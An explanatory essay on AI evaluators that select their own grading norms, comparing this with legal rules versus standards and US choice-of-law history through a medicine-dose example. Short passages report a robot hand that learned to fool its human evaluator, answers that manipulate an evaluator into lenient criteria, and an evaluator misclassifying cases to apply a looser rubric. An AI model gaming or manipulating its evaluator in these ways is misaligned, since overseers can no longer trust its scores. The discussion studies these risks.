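# Letting an AI evaluator choose which norms apply to each case

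## What an evaluator that chooses its own norms does

An AI evaluator is an AI model that judges the outputs or actions of another model or of a person. Most are large language models, and engineers often call this use of them "LLM-as-a-judge". The evaluator takes a case, usually a request with one or more answers and sometimes a record of actions, and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a preference between answers, or a decision to accept or reject.

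The consequences of an evaluator's verdict depend on how it is used. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, an evaluator scores them, and training shifts the model toward answers that score well. An evaluator used this way is called a reward model, and its tendencies carry over to the model it trains. Developers also use verdicts to compare models on the same set of questions. Companies that run AI agents (models that act through software tools) use evaluators to monitor them. This monitoring often covers the agent's separate steps, because an agent can reach a correct result by a faulty route. Online platforms can also let an evaluator decide whether a post stays up. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, found that rubrics recur across model evaluation, training and safety work. A rubric is an explicit list of criteria that breaks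 a judgement of quality into parts an evaluator can check one at a time.

A norm is any requirement of conduct or quality by which someone could judge a case. A criterion is a norm worded for use in a particular case. People used to settle both before the evaluator saw a case. Some evaluators now select or write the criteria themselves for each case, and so take over the choice of how much to fix in advance and how much to leave to whoever decides. Legal scholars have long studied this choice in judges and officials.

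### Two answers about a medicine dose

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) an adult can take in a day. Answer A is precise and blunt. It says to take one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and never more than eight in 24 hours, because more can destroy the liver. Answer B is vaguer. It says the safe amount depends on the person's health and other medicines, tells the user to follow the packet, and urges them to call a pharmacist before taking any more.

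Accuracy, caution and clarity are all reasonable norms for judging these answers. A wins on accuracy because it gives specific figures that are right for most healthy adults. B wins on caution because a pharmacist would ask about liver disease, low body weight and cold remedies that contain the same drug, and A mentions none of these. A also wins on clarity because the reader can act on it at once. Two evaluators could each apply their norm correctly and still return opposite verdicts. If those verdicts were training rewards, one of the resulting models would answer such questions with numbers and the other with referrals.

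*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. A user complains of tiredness and poor concentration. One candidate reply raises the possibility of a brain tumour, and another tells the user to relax and sleep. The preferred reply depends on the order in which the judge ranks accuracy, referral to experts and easing anxiety. Each of these principles is desirable on its own, so the problem can't be solved by removing a bad one. Buyl and colleagues use the term "alignment discretion" for the judge's latitude to decide which AI behaviour is better, given the developer's goals and principles.

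### Four degrees of delegation

Whoever sets up an evaluator can give away more or less of this choice:

1. The developer hands the evaluator a norm, and the evaluator applies it.
2. The developer writes a fixed list of norms, and some procedure draws from the list for each case.
3. The developer writes a standing guideline on how to make criteria, and the evaluator writes the criteria for each case under it, as in the system that Jia, Yang and colleagues built in *Open Rubric System* (2026).
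4. The evaluator writes its own principles from the question and the answers, with no guideline above them, as Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model to do in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025).

Developers have not settled on one of these. The baselines in *EvoRS* (2026) include a fixed rubric, a rubric that gains criteria during training, and a new rubric created for each pair of answers.

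*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example of giving the evaluator a norm. It addresses a weakness in ordinary reward models, which learn from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The data usually doesn't include the person's reason. A customer-service bot may need brief answers and a research assistant detailed ones, but a trained reward model will score answers for both in the same way. RewardAnything takes a principle in plain language along with the prompt and the candidate answers, and returns written reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking. Changing the principle can reverse the ranking without retraining.

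The team wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, using 150 for training and 50 for a benchmark called RABench. Ten models wrote answers meant to follow each principle, four strong models judged the answers, and an algorithm kept the orderings on which enough of the judges agreed. Two people then checked every item, which left 1,002 rankings. RewardAnything, a small model with 8 billion parameters, ordered 81.9% of answer pairs correctly. Three conventional reward models scored between 63% and 71%. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, but its score is probably inflated because it was one of the four judges used to define the correct order. When the team removed the principles from both training and use, RewardAnything's accuracy fell to 67.4%.

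A separate test is closer to the dose example. Some pairs in RM-Bench, an older benchmark, set a short correct answer against a long, well-formatted wrong one, and reward models often choose the wrong one because of its formatting. The team gave RewardAnything a principle that put factual correctness above length and style, and it picked the correct answer in 84.4% of these hard pairs, against 76.7% for the next best model. They then used the evaluator as the only source of reward in training another model, Qwen3-8B, with 2,000 prompts and a single principle about how to refuse dangerous requests. The trained model wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests than before, and more of its proper refusals expressed sympathy and offered an alternative. A developer can therefore change a model's behavior by writing a principle for its evaluator, but someone still has to know which principle to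 write before the cases arrive.

Anthropic's original Constitutional AI method drew its norms from a fixed list. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Constitutional AI* to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They showed a "feedback model" a conversation, two possible replies and one principle, such as an instruction to prefer what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They used the probability the model gave each reply as a label for training a separate preference model, which later supplied the rewards. The method produced 182,831 such comparisons.

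The list held 16 principles, and for each comparison the program drew one at random. No one, human or machine, asked which principle suited the case. Had the dose question been in the data, with accuracy and caution on the list, the label would have gone to A or B depending on the draw. Over many similar comparisons the luck evens out. If $p_k$ is the probability that the feedback model gives to answer A under principle $k$, and each principle is equally likely to come up, the expected label is

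$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} p_k$$

and a preference model that learns from thousands of these labels will approach that average. The random draw therefore works as a weighting scheme, and a rather crude one: a norm that appears in four near-identical principles holds four tickets in the lottery.

Bai and colleagues found that mixing the principles gave notably more robust preference scores than using one principle throughout, although they describe this as a qualitative observation and give no figure. But averaging doesn't ensure that each principle is relevant to the case. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the method has no explicit step for checking whether a rule applies to the situation. A principle against racist replies could come up for the paracetamol question, and the feedback model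 would still have to favour A or B on that ground.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the company's reasons to its model, Claude, and generally favours judgement over strict rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to rank possible responses, and these rankings can serve as training data for later models. A model's judgement, guided by the document, has therefore partly replaced the lottery.

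### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by how much each settles in advance. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as an example of a rule. A driver who goes faster has broken it, whether or not the speed was sensible. A duty to drive reasonably is a standard, so a court has to decide afterwards what was reasonable on that road in that weather. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that a rule gets its content ex ante, before anyone acts, while a standard gets its content ex post, when someone applies it to what has already happened.

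Kaplow separates the question of when a law's content is set from how detailed the law is. The distinction matters for evaluators because precise wording can mislead readers about when a criterion was set. If an evaluator writes the criterion "states the maximum number of tablets in 24 hours" after reading answers A and B, it is supplying the content of a standard late, even though the criterion has a yes-or-no answer, like a speed limit. Neither the model that wrote the answers nor anyone else could have known of the criterion beforehand. Less precise wording can also be fixed in advance. One of the RewardAnything principles, which the developer worded beforehand, asks for higher scores for an encouraging and helpful tone, but most of what it requires emerges only when the evaluator applies it to a particular answer.

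### Hart's open fringe and Dworkin's two kinds of discretion

Even a firm rule leaves something to decide. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning", made up of standard instances that nobody doubts, and a "penumbra" of cases that the word neither clearly covers nor clearly leaves out. Logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because the open question is whether the case falls under the rule. Someone has to decide and take responsibility for deciding. Hart did not think such decisions were arbitrary. He thought they could be better or worse, and the standard for judging them seems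 to be some idea of what the law ought to be.

An evaluator might have the rule "reject any answer that recommends more than the packet allows". An answer that tells a healthy adult to take twelve tablets is in the core of this rule. An answer that confirms a higher dose that the user's doctor has already prescribed is in the fringe, and the evaluator has to decide whether to extend the rule to it.

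Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the same debate, doubted that words alone could settle even the core cases. His example was a military truck, in perfect working order, that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller had little quarrel with Hart's account of the fringe, and objected instead to the claim that language alone determines the clear cases. The dose rule can raise the same problem. If a nurse asks how hospitals treat a liver condition, and the answer correctly describes a dose that no packet would allow, the answer breaks the rule's wording without defeating its purpose. If Fuller is right, an evaluator needs some grasp of purpose even for cases that look easy. If Hart is right, it can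 apply the words in the core and needs judgement only at the edge, so it has to be trusted with much less.

In *The Model of Rules*, Ronald Dworkin (1967) distinguished the kinds of discretion a judge might have when the rules run out. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in a weak sense, because the order binds him but he must use judgement to follow it. A sergeant ordered to pick any five men has strong discretion, because no standard from above binds him on that point. (Dworkin noted a further weak sense, in which nobody can overturn an official's decision.) Dworkin read Hart and his allies as giving judges strong discretion in cases no rule covers, and he rejected that view. He argued that legal principles, such as the principle that no one should profit from his own wrong, still bind a judge in those cases, so the judge can get the answer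 wrong.

An evaluator that works under a standing guideline has weak discretion over its norms, while one that writes its principles freely has something close to strong discretion, even if training has pushed its verdicts toward human preferences. The feedback model in Constitutional AI had no discretion over which principle to use, and weak discretion over what the principle required. If no one reviews a reward model's scores before they are used in training, the model also has final authority over them.

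When the evaluator has weak discretion, an auditor who thinks it chose the wrong norm can call the choice a mistake and cite the instruction it breached. When the evaluator has strong discretion, there is no such instruction, so the auditor can appeal only to general demands such as consistency and good sense.

### Which norm, what it means, how much it weighs

An evaluator makes at least three choices when it applies its values, and each of them can reverse the verdict on the paracetamol answers.

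The evaluator has to settle which norms bear on the case. With accuracy alone in play A wins, and with caution alone B wins.

The evaluator also has to decide what a norm means. Caution could mean sending the reader to a professional, which favours B. But if it means making an overdose less likely, A has a good claim, since it states the ceiling and the reason for it, and a person in pain at midnight may never ring a pharmacist. He and colleagues give the example of "minimize harm", which a model may apply only to physical injury or also to emotional and reputational damage, switching between the two unpredictably. They also put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift during a lockdown for a deadly virus and told it to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harm to humans. GPT-4 shut a couple in the lift to protect them. Told later that some time had passed, it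 let them out under the same laws, on the ground that further confinement risked more harm than good.

If several norms apply, the evaluator must also decide how much weight to give each one, because enough extra weight on caution will rank B above A.

A verdict for B doesn't by itself show why the evaluator chose it. The evaluator may have ignored accuracy, read caution as a duty to refer, or considered all three norms and let caution outweigh the others. Buyl and colleagues likewise complain that preference data in general records which answer won but not why. The right fix also depends on the reason. A sharper definition of caution will help an evaluator that misreads the word, but not one that never considered caution.

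## Deciding whether to write the norms in advance

Before an evaluator sees its first case, its developer has to decide how much to write down. Kaplow analysed the lawmaker's version of this decision in terms of cost. A legislature that writes a rule works out once what the law requires of a given kind of conduct, whereas under a standard each person who acts and each court that judges has to work it out again. Rules therefore tend to cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more later, because people must pay a lawyer to predict what a court will find reasonable, or guess, and the court must then decide for itself.

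Whether writing a norm in advance takes less work than deciding case by case depends largely on how often the situation arises. If thousands of firms dispose of the same chemical every week, a regulator can study it once and set a limit so that each firm doesn't have to repeat the study. If a situation comes up once in a decade, detailed work on it in advance will probably be wasted. Kaplow also expected conduct to follow rules more closely than standards when people can easily find out what a rule requires. A driver can read a speed limit off a sign, but has to guess what speed a court will later call reasonable.

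### The break-even number of cases

A developer can put the same trade-off into a formula. Let $F_R$ be the cost of writing a fixed rubric and $c_R$ the cost of applying it to one case. Let $F_D$ and $c_D$ be the matching costs when the evaluator chooses the norms itself. Over $n$ cases the rubric costs $F_R + n c_R$ and delegation costs $F_D + n c_D$. The two totals are equal at

$$n^* = \frac{F_R - F_D}{c_D - c_R}$$

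which is the difference in writing cost divided by the difference in cost per case.

In an example with invented figures, a fixed rubric for questions about medicine doses costs 4,000 dollars to write, mostly for a pharmacist's time, and 0.01 dollars per case to apply. Delegation costs 200 dollars to set up and 0.05 dollars per case, because the evaluator has to produce criteria as well as apply them. The two methods cost the same at 95,000 cases, which is the 3,800-dollar difference in setup cost divided by the 0.04-dollar difference per case. Delegation is cheaper for 10,000 cases, at 700 dollars in total compared with 4,100 for the rubric, but for a million cases it costs 50,200 dollars compared with 14,000.

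Wrong verdicts cost money too. If the fixed rubric is wrong in 3 percent of cases and the delegated choice in 2 percent, adding the expected cost of errors to each option's cost per case moves the break-even point.

| Cost of one wrong verdict | Rubric, per case | Delegation, per case | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars | 0.01 | 0.05 | 95,000 cases |
| 1 dollar | 0.04 | 0.07 | about 126,700 cases |
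| 3 dollars | 0.10 | 0.11 | 380,000 cases |
| 4 dollars | 0.13 | 0.13 | none: delegation is always cheaper |
| 10 dollars | 0.31 | 0.25 | none: delegation is always cheaper |

Before counting errors, the rubric costs four cents less per case to run, but delegation makes one fewer error per hundred cases, so the two break even on running costs when an error costs 4 dollars. If errors cost more than that, delegation is cheaper both to set up and to run.

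This result depends on which method makes more errors. If the error rates were reversed, with 2 percent for the rubric and 3 percent for delegation, an error cost of 10 dollars would lower the break-even point to about 27,100 cases. A developer can't tell which situation applies without measuring both error rates on the task.

The comparison also treats the rubric as fixed. Kaplow warned against comparing a simple rule with a detailed standard and concluding that the standard form fits better, because a lawmaker can write a detailed rule too. Suppose another 2,000 dollars of the pharmacist's time would cut the rubric's error rate to 2 percent. The error rates would then be equal, so the price of an error would no longer affect the comparison, and the break-even point would be 5,800 divided by 0.04, or 145,000 cases. A developer with a million cases and expensive errors should buy the better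 rubric.

$n$ must count only the cases that the same rubric can judge. If an evaluator handles a million requests a month and 2,000 of them concern medicine doses, only those 2,000 can justify the work of writing a dose rubric. Kaplow made a similar point about negligence law, where accidents are common but any particular kind of accident may be rare. A general-purpose evaluator is in much the same position, so the economic case for delegating the choice of norms to it is stronger than its total traffic suggests.

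### Rules that catch too much or too little

The rubric's error rate in the example reflects a familiar defect of rules. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner listed among the drawbacks of precision that a precise rule fits its purpose imperfectly. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer used the example of a restaurant that bans dogs to spare its customers a nuisance. The ban keeps out a quiet, well-trained dog and does nothing about a customer who shouts.

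A dose rubric might require every answer to state the maximum number of tablets in 24 hours. That requirement is over-inclusive because it applies even when a user has just swallowed thirty tablets and needs to call emergency services. It is also under-inclusive as a test of caution, since an answer can get full marks for stating the limit without mentioning the cold remedies that contain the same drug.

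Schauer argued that a rule makes a difference only when it conflicts with its purpose. If a decision-maker may drop the rule whenever doing so would better serve that purpose, the purpose decides every case and the rule is only advice. So a developer who tells an evaluator to apply a rubric "unless the result seems wrong" has still left the choice to the evaluator, and has written a rubric without gaining its predictability.

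It can still be rational to follow a rule in a case that it fits badly. Suppose the rubric gives 3 wrong verdicts in 100. An evaluator allowed to depart from it might correct two of those and spoil four of the other 97, which leaves five wrong verdicts. Allowing exceptions helps only if the evaluator corrects more verdicts than it spoils.

### Notice, equal treatment and limits on power

Apart from cost, one reason to write norms in advance is to let people comply with them. Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) tells the story of King Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. In one attempt, Rex decides to judge each year's disputes after the year has ended and to give full reasons for his decisions. His subjects object that they needed the rules before they acted. An evaluator that writes its criteria after reading the answers also gives its reasons too late to help anyone who wanted to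 comply.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977) that law must be able to guide the people subject to it, so it should be public, clear, fairly stable and set out beforehand. Kaplow's model covers part of this, since it includes what people spend to learn the law and how far they adjust their conduct, but it leaves out the unfairness of penalising someone who had no way to know the law. That unfairness matters if an evaluator removes a person's post or rejects a contractor's work. There is no comparable unfairness when an evaluator judges two draft answers in a training run, although the people who build the model still need to know what the training rewards.

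A published rule also makes equal treatment easier to secure and check. Bernstein (2025), in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, criticises the US Supreme Court for relying on broad standards it created, which give judges wide discretion and often lead to inconsistent outcomes in the lower courts. A company that uses a single model for every case avoids the variation Bernstein describes, which comes from many judges reading one text differently, but the model can still treat two similar cases differently.

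Writing rules in advance moves power from whoever applies them to whoever writes them. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) observe that developers often choose their models' principles opaquely and with too little public scrutiny. They propose drawing more of those principles from law, because legislatures and courts answer to the public in ways that private companies do not. Even if a fixed rubric's author is unaccountable, the people it affects still have something to read and contest. They have less when an AI evaluator chooses the norms, unless it records the norm it chose and someone reviews the record.

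Raz did not think these virtues make a law good. He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which serves both good and bad purposes. Similarly, a rubric can be public, stable and evenly applied and still reward flattery.

### What changes when a model applies the norms

Kaplow was writing about courts, where applying a standard takes hours of expensive professional time. A model can apply one for a few cents, and the price keeps falling. If the delegated choice in the example cost 0.02 dollars per case instead of 0.05, the original break-even point of 95,000 cases, which ignores errors, would rise to 380,000. On its own, that would favour delegation. But a model can also help draft the fixed rubric. If that cut the writing cost from 4,000 dollars to 1,000, and delegation still cost 0.05 dollars per case, the break-even point would fall to 20,000 cases. With both changes it would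 be 80,000, close to the original figure. Because cheaper computation lowers the cost of both rules and standards, errors matter more in choosing between them.

A model can also repeat the same mistake every time a certain kind of case appears. Many human judges who apply one standard will make many different mistakes, and an appeal court can compare their decisions. If a model gets 2 percent of a million cases wrong, the 20,000 wrong verdicts might be scattered with no pattern, or they might be every question about children's doses, if such questions make up 2 percent of the total. The break-even formula gives both evaluators the same score, but the second is useless for children's doses and could hurt someone.

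Both methods can repeat the same mistake across many cases. A bad line in a fixed rubric applies to every case, and a delegated evaluator may misread "caution" the same way each time. The rubric's mistake is easier to find because a pharmacist can read the text before anyone uses it. To find the evaluator's mistake, someone has to collect the criteria it used in many cases and look for a pattern.

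The pattern of verdicts matters even more when they train another model. A person can read a law before acting, but a model in reinforcement learning usually never sees the rubric and adjusts to whatever earned a high score, so publishing the rubric does not by itself give the model notice. The model can learn an unwritten standard if the evaluator applies it consistently over thousands of cases, and it will learn a written rule badly if the evaluator applies it erratically. Scattered errors mostly add noise, but the model learns an error that always affects the same kind of case.

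People also learn from enforcement. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) models a state that sometimes leaves its laws unenforced because enforcement is expensive. If the state ignores a clear breach of a rule, people learn that it lacks the capacity to enforce, and they can break the rule to some extent without being punished. If the state ignores conduct that may or may not breach a standard, people can't tell as easily whether it lacks that capacity, and their uncertainty can keep them compliant even when the state couldn't have punished them.

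On this reasoning, a fixed rubric would be easier to exploit than a delegated choice, because a gap in it stays in the same place. But the part of the argument that depends on caution applies poorly to training a model. A person may obey an unclear law for fear of a penalty, whereas reinforcement learning tries an enormous number of answers, so vagueness alone offers little protection if the evaluator has any consistent weakness.

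*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, with rewards from a human evaluator watching through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. Training exploited a consistent weakness in the evaluator's judgement, not a flaw in a written rule.

### Could machines write every rule in advance?

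Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argue that technology will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. A legislature would state a goal, and machines with enough data would translate it into a huge catalogue of simple commands, one for each situation. Casey and Niblett call these commands micro-directives. A person facing a legal choice would receive the command that fits the circumstances. For example, a driver might see a speed limit on the dashboard adjusted for the rain, the traffic and the driver's experience. The law would fit each case as closely as a standard does, and people would know what it required before acting, as they do with a rule.

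Casey and Niblett predict that $F_R$, the cost of writing rules in the break-even formula, will collapse. In Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, the legal scholar John McGinnis instead expects computing power to favour standards and judge-made law. The main disadvantage of standards is that people can't easily tell how a court will apply them, and that disadvantage shrinks as software gets better at searching past decisions and predicting new ones. Standards would still develop as courts meet new facts. Both forecasts rely on much the same predictive technology, but they differ over whether lawmakers will use it to issue commands, or citizens and their lawyers will use it to forecast decisions.

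An evaluator's closest equivalent to a micro-directive is a criterion that a model writes for a particular request. It is precise and suits the case, and because it is fixed before any answer exists, it can't favour one. It gives notice only if the answering model, or its developer, can see it.

Someone or something still has to choose the criteria in such a catalogue. The goal "reward safe and useful answers about medicines" doesn't specify how to balance accuracy against caution, so a model that turns it into ten thousand precise criteria has to set that balance in each one. Although the catalogue would be fixed in advance, a model would have chosen most of the norms. The catalogue would also be too long for a developer to read in full, so the developer could not vouch for it as a pharmacist can vouch for a page of dose criteria.

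Even a plain rule can change when it is translated into code. Nay cites an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, who asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of simple speed limits. The programmers worked independently, and their programs, run on the same real driving data, differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued. A programmer has to decide questions that the speed limit leaves open, such as whether a driver who hovers around the limit for a minute has committed one offence or twenty. A single model would at least translate the rule consistently, but it would apply one reading everywhere, whether or not the lawmaker would have agreed with it.

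### Nay's case for standards

Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, thinks that developers should direct AI systems mainly by standards. Nay holds that standards are expensive to instil and validate through training but cheap to deploy afterwards, because a model that has learned a standard can apply it to situations that nobody listed. If that is right, standards for AI have the cost structure that Kaplow found in rules, with high costs at the start and low costs per case, so a high volume of cases would favour standards.

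The argument against rules is that nobody can list enough of them. Nay imagines an AI financial adviser told to maximise a client's expected wealth at retirement. It takes enormous risks, because a small chance of a vast fortune raises the average. The designers change the goal to maximising the probability of a comfortable minimum. The next client retires with assets that are valuable on paper but can't be sold without ruining their price. Each fix leaves other gaps. Nay proposes adding an instruction to serve as the client's fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty to act in another person's interests. Many court decisions establish what that duty allows and forbids advisers to do, and a model can learn from them.

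Nay tested whether models had learned any of this, using thousands of questions built from US court opinions on fiduciary duties. OpenAI's newest model at the start of 2023 answered 78 percent correctly, the release before it 73 percent, and a model from 2020 only 27 percent, which was worse than guessing. Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are better evidence of the direction of progress than of what a current model can do. The questions test whether a model recognises how a court assessed someone's conduct, but an evaluator must also notice that a fiduciary duty is relevant to a case when nobody has mentioned one.

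Nay's cost argument is stronger for model developers than for their customers. Someone who sets up an evaluator usually starts from a model that another company has already trained, so they don't have to pay to instill the standard. They still have to pay to validate it on the new task, which may well cost more than the 200 dollars in the example. Checking a standard takes many varied cases and expert opinions about each, whereas a pharmacist can check a short rubric largely by reading it.

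The benefit of accumulated decisions also varies from norm to norm. Courts have long interpreted "reasonable care" and "fiduciary", but they have built no such record for "helpful" or "engaging". For "caution" in an answer about paracetamol, the only sources are medical guidance and professional practice. Nay values law partly because a human court can finally settle what a legal standard means. Nobody has that authority over an evaluator's standard unless the developer gives it to someone. A developer who delegates the choice of norms would therefore do well to borrow a standard that a profession has already worked out, and to name the person who settles disputes about it.

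Kolt and colleagues suggest borrowing lawyers' methods as well as their standards. When a model's instructions don't settle a case, it could reason from earlier decisions in similar cases or follow agreed conventions for interpreting a text. These methods narrow an evaluator's discretion without requiring anyone to foresee every case.

### Anthropic's mix of judgement and fixed constraints

Anthropic had to make this choice when it wrote its current constitution for Claude. Askell and colleagues grant that rules are predictable and transparent and that breaches are easy to identify. They still prefer judgement, because rules don't cover every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their purpose. A model using judgement can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations. In Kaplow's terms, this is an argument from variety, since a general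 assistant gets so many kinds of request that most are rare.

The constitution gives another reason, which has no counterpart in Kaplow. Training a model on a narrow rule can affect its character more widely. The constitution's example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional topic, even when that doesn't serve the user. A model trained on this rule might come to put protecting itself ahead of the needs of the person it is talking to. This worry applies directly to evaluators whose verdicts train other models. A rubric that gives points for every referral to a pharmacist could teach a model something broader than caution about drugs. The constitution presents its example as a risk, and the size of the effect is an empirical question.

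Askell and colleagues say clear rules make the most sense when errors would be serious enough to make predictability critical, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would give others an incentive to manipulate the model. Anthropic therefore keeps a short list of "hard constraints" on especially high-stakes behaviour, such as helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties.

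The constraints also guard against failed training. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the constitution in which Anthropic acknowledges that it keeps them, along with a priority on safety, mainly because it worries that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail. Mowshowitz imagines a rock inscribed with an instruction to do the right thing. Anyone who fully understood the instruction would need neither it nor any other rules.

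Claude's constitution has a good deal of structure between its constraints and free judgement. The legal scholar Yuval Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that much of it consists of broad principles, but that it also defines terms, ranks priorities, separates strong duties from weak ones and works through examples. A standing guideline for an evaluator can use all of these devices, each of which narrows the choice of norms without fixing the criteria for any one case.

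The constitution governs how Claude behaves, but it isn't a manual for grading other models' work. Askell and colleagues wrote it for Anthropic's general-access models and add that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A developer who uses Claude as an evaluator therefore can't assume that the document settles which norms should decide a case. Unreliable judgement also does more harm in an evaluator than in an assistant. An assistant that is unsure about a dose can ask the user a question or explain its doubt, but most evaluators have to return a verdict on the material they are given. An evaluator's poor judgement can also pass into a trained model and affect everyone who uses it, while an assistant's reaches one user at a time.

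The three conditions for rules do apply here. Errors about overdoses can kill, so a developer might fix the safety limits for common drugs and leave the rest to the evaluator. If tests show that the evaluator handles children's doses badly, the developer should give it a fixed rubric for those until it improves. Manipulation is a particular danger in training, because an answer that persuades the evaluator to use a more lenient criterion earns a higher reward, and the trained model learns to do it again. A rule that nothing in an answer may change the criteria for judging it takes almost no effort to write and applies to every case.

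## What happened when courts could choose which law applied

American courts have faced a problem similar to the evaluator's. When a dispute touches several states whose laws differ, a court has to choose one state's law before deciding who wins. Lawyers call this field conflict of laws, or choice of law. Until the 1960s, courts mostly chose by fixed rules. Most states then gave judges much more freedom to choose case by case, and scholars tallied how the outcomes changed.

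### The place of injury

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes Restatements, which organize the law that courts have built up across the states. A Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it. According to Vázquez's *Introduction to Symposium on the Third Restatement of Conflict of Laws* (2016), the Institute began its First Restatement of Conflict of Laws in 1923 under Joseph Beale of Harvard and adopted it in 1934.

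For torts, meaning civil wrongs such as careless driving, the First Restatement's rule was to apply the law of the "place of wrong", the state where the last event needed to make someone liable took place. *1st Restatement of the Conflict of Laws on Torts* also includes rules for particular harms. In a poisoning, for example, the place of wrong is where the poison takes effect, even if the poisoner administered it in another state.

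An Alabama case from 1892, *Alabama Great Southern Railroad v. Carroll*, applied an early version of the rule. An Alabama railway employed an Alabama man as a brakeman. Its workers in Alabama failed to notice a faulty link between two wagons, and the link broke after the train crossed into Mississippi, injuring him. Alabama law would have let him recover damages, but Mississippi law would not. He lost because he was injured in Mississippi, even though everything else had happened in Alabama. The legal scholar David Cavers complained in 1933 that the Restatement's approach put certainty and uniformity above every other aim.

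### How judges got round the rules

When a rule assigns each kind of issue to a particular state's law, the judge still has to decide what kind of issue a case raises. In *Grant v. McAuliffe* (1953), Californians collided in Arizona and the driver at fault died. Arizona law ended the claim at his death. The California court classed the survival of a claim as a matter of procedure, and since courts use their own procedure, California law applied. In *Haumschild v. Continental Casualty* (1959), a Wisconsin woman sued her husband over a crash in California, where spouses could not sue each other. The Wisconsin court treated this as a question of family law, governed by the law of the couple's home state.

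Judges could also refuse to apply another state's law because it offended their own state's public policy. Borchers (1997), in *Courts and the Second Conflicts Restatement*, cites *Kilberg v. Northeast Airlines* (1961). A New York passenger had died in a plane crash in Massachusetts, where the law capped damages for wrongful death. New York's highest court refused to apply the cap, both because it offended New York policy and because the court classed the measure of damages as procedural.

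Georgia courts still choose the applicable law by the place of injury, with a qualification that Apolinsky and Van Detta (2020) call idiosyncratic in *The Antebellum Irony of Georgia's Conflict of Laws*. In *Coon v. Medical Center* (2017), the state's supreme court confirmed that when the other state has no statute on the point, Georgia courts apply the common law as Georgia judges understand it. A Georgia court can therefore apply Georgia's view of the law even when the injury happened in Alabama.

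These judges may well have reached fairer results than the rule would have given. But in their opinions they described the choice between two laws as a matter of classification, so a reader can't easily tell how much the result they preferred influenced the classification.

An evaluator with fixed rubrics can do the same thing. Suppose a developer supplies a strict rubric for "medical advice" and a looser one for "general information". The paracetamol question fits either heading. An evaluator that leans towards the blunt answer A can classify the question as general information and apply the looser rubric perfectly. An audit that checks only whether the evaluator applied the rubric correctly will miss this, so the developer needs to test the classification as well.

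### *Babcock v. Jackson* and what followed

In 1963, New York's highest court openly abandoned the place-of-injury rule. Georgia Babcock had left Rochester, New York, with her friends the Jacksons for a weekend in Canada, and Mr Jackson drove into a stone wall in Ontario. An Ontario statute barred a guest passenger from suing the driver, but New York had no such law. The court in *Babcock v. Jackson* said it would apply the law of the place with the greatest concern with the specific issue. Everyone involved lived in New York, so New York law applied and Babcock could sue.

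The legal scholar Brainerd Currie had already been developing such a method, called interest analysis. The court asks what policy lies behind each law and whether applying the law in this case would serve that policy. If Ontario passed its statute to protect Ontario insurers from friends who collude, it gains nothing from applying the statute when the driver and his insurer are from New York. Currie called this a false conflict, because only one place has a stake in the outcome. When both places have a stake, he thought the court should generally apply its own law.

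Robert Leflar proposed in 1966 that courts weigh five considerations when choosing which law applied, including "the better rule of law". Leflar thought judges already preferred the law they considered sounder and ought to say so. An obvious risk is that judges will consider their own state's law sounder, though they don't always. Borchers cites a 1978 case in which California's supreme court declined to apply a California rule partly because it was archaic.

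The American Law Institute had begun a Second Restatement in 1952, expecting to update the First. By the time it published the result in 1971, courts had diverged so far that there was no common law to restate. Section 6 of the document lists seven factors:

- the needs of the interstate and international systems
- the policies of the forum, meaning the state where the court sits
- the policies and interests of other states
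- the protection of justified expectations
- the basic policies of the field of law
- certainty, predictability and uniformity of result
- ease of finding and applying the law

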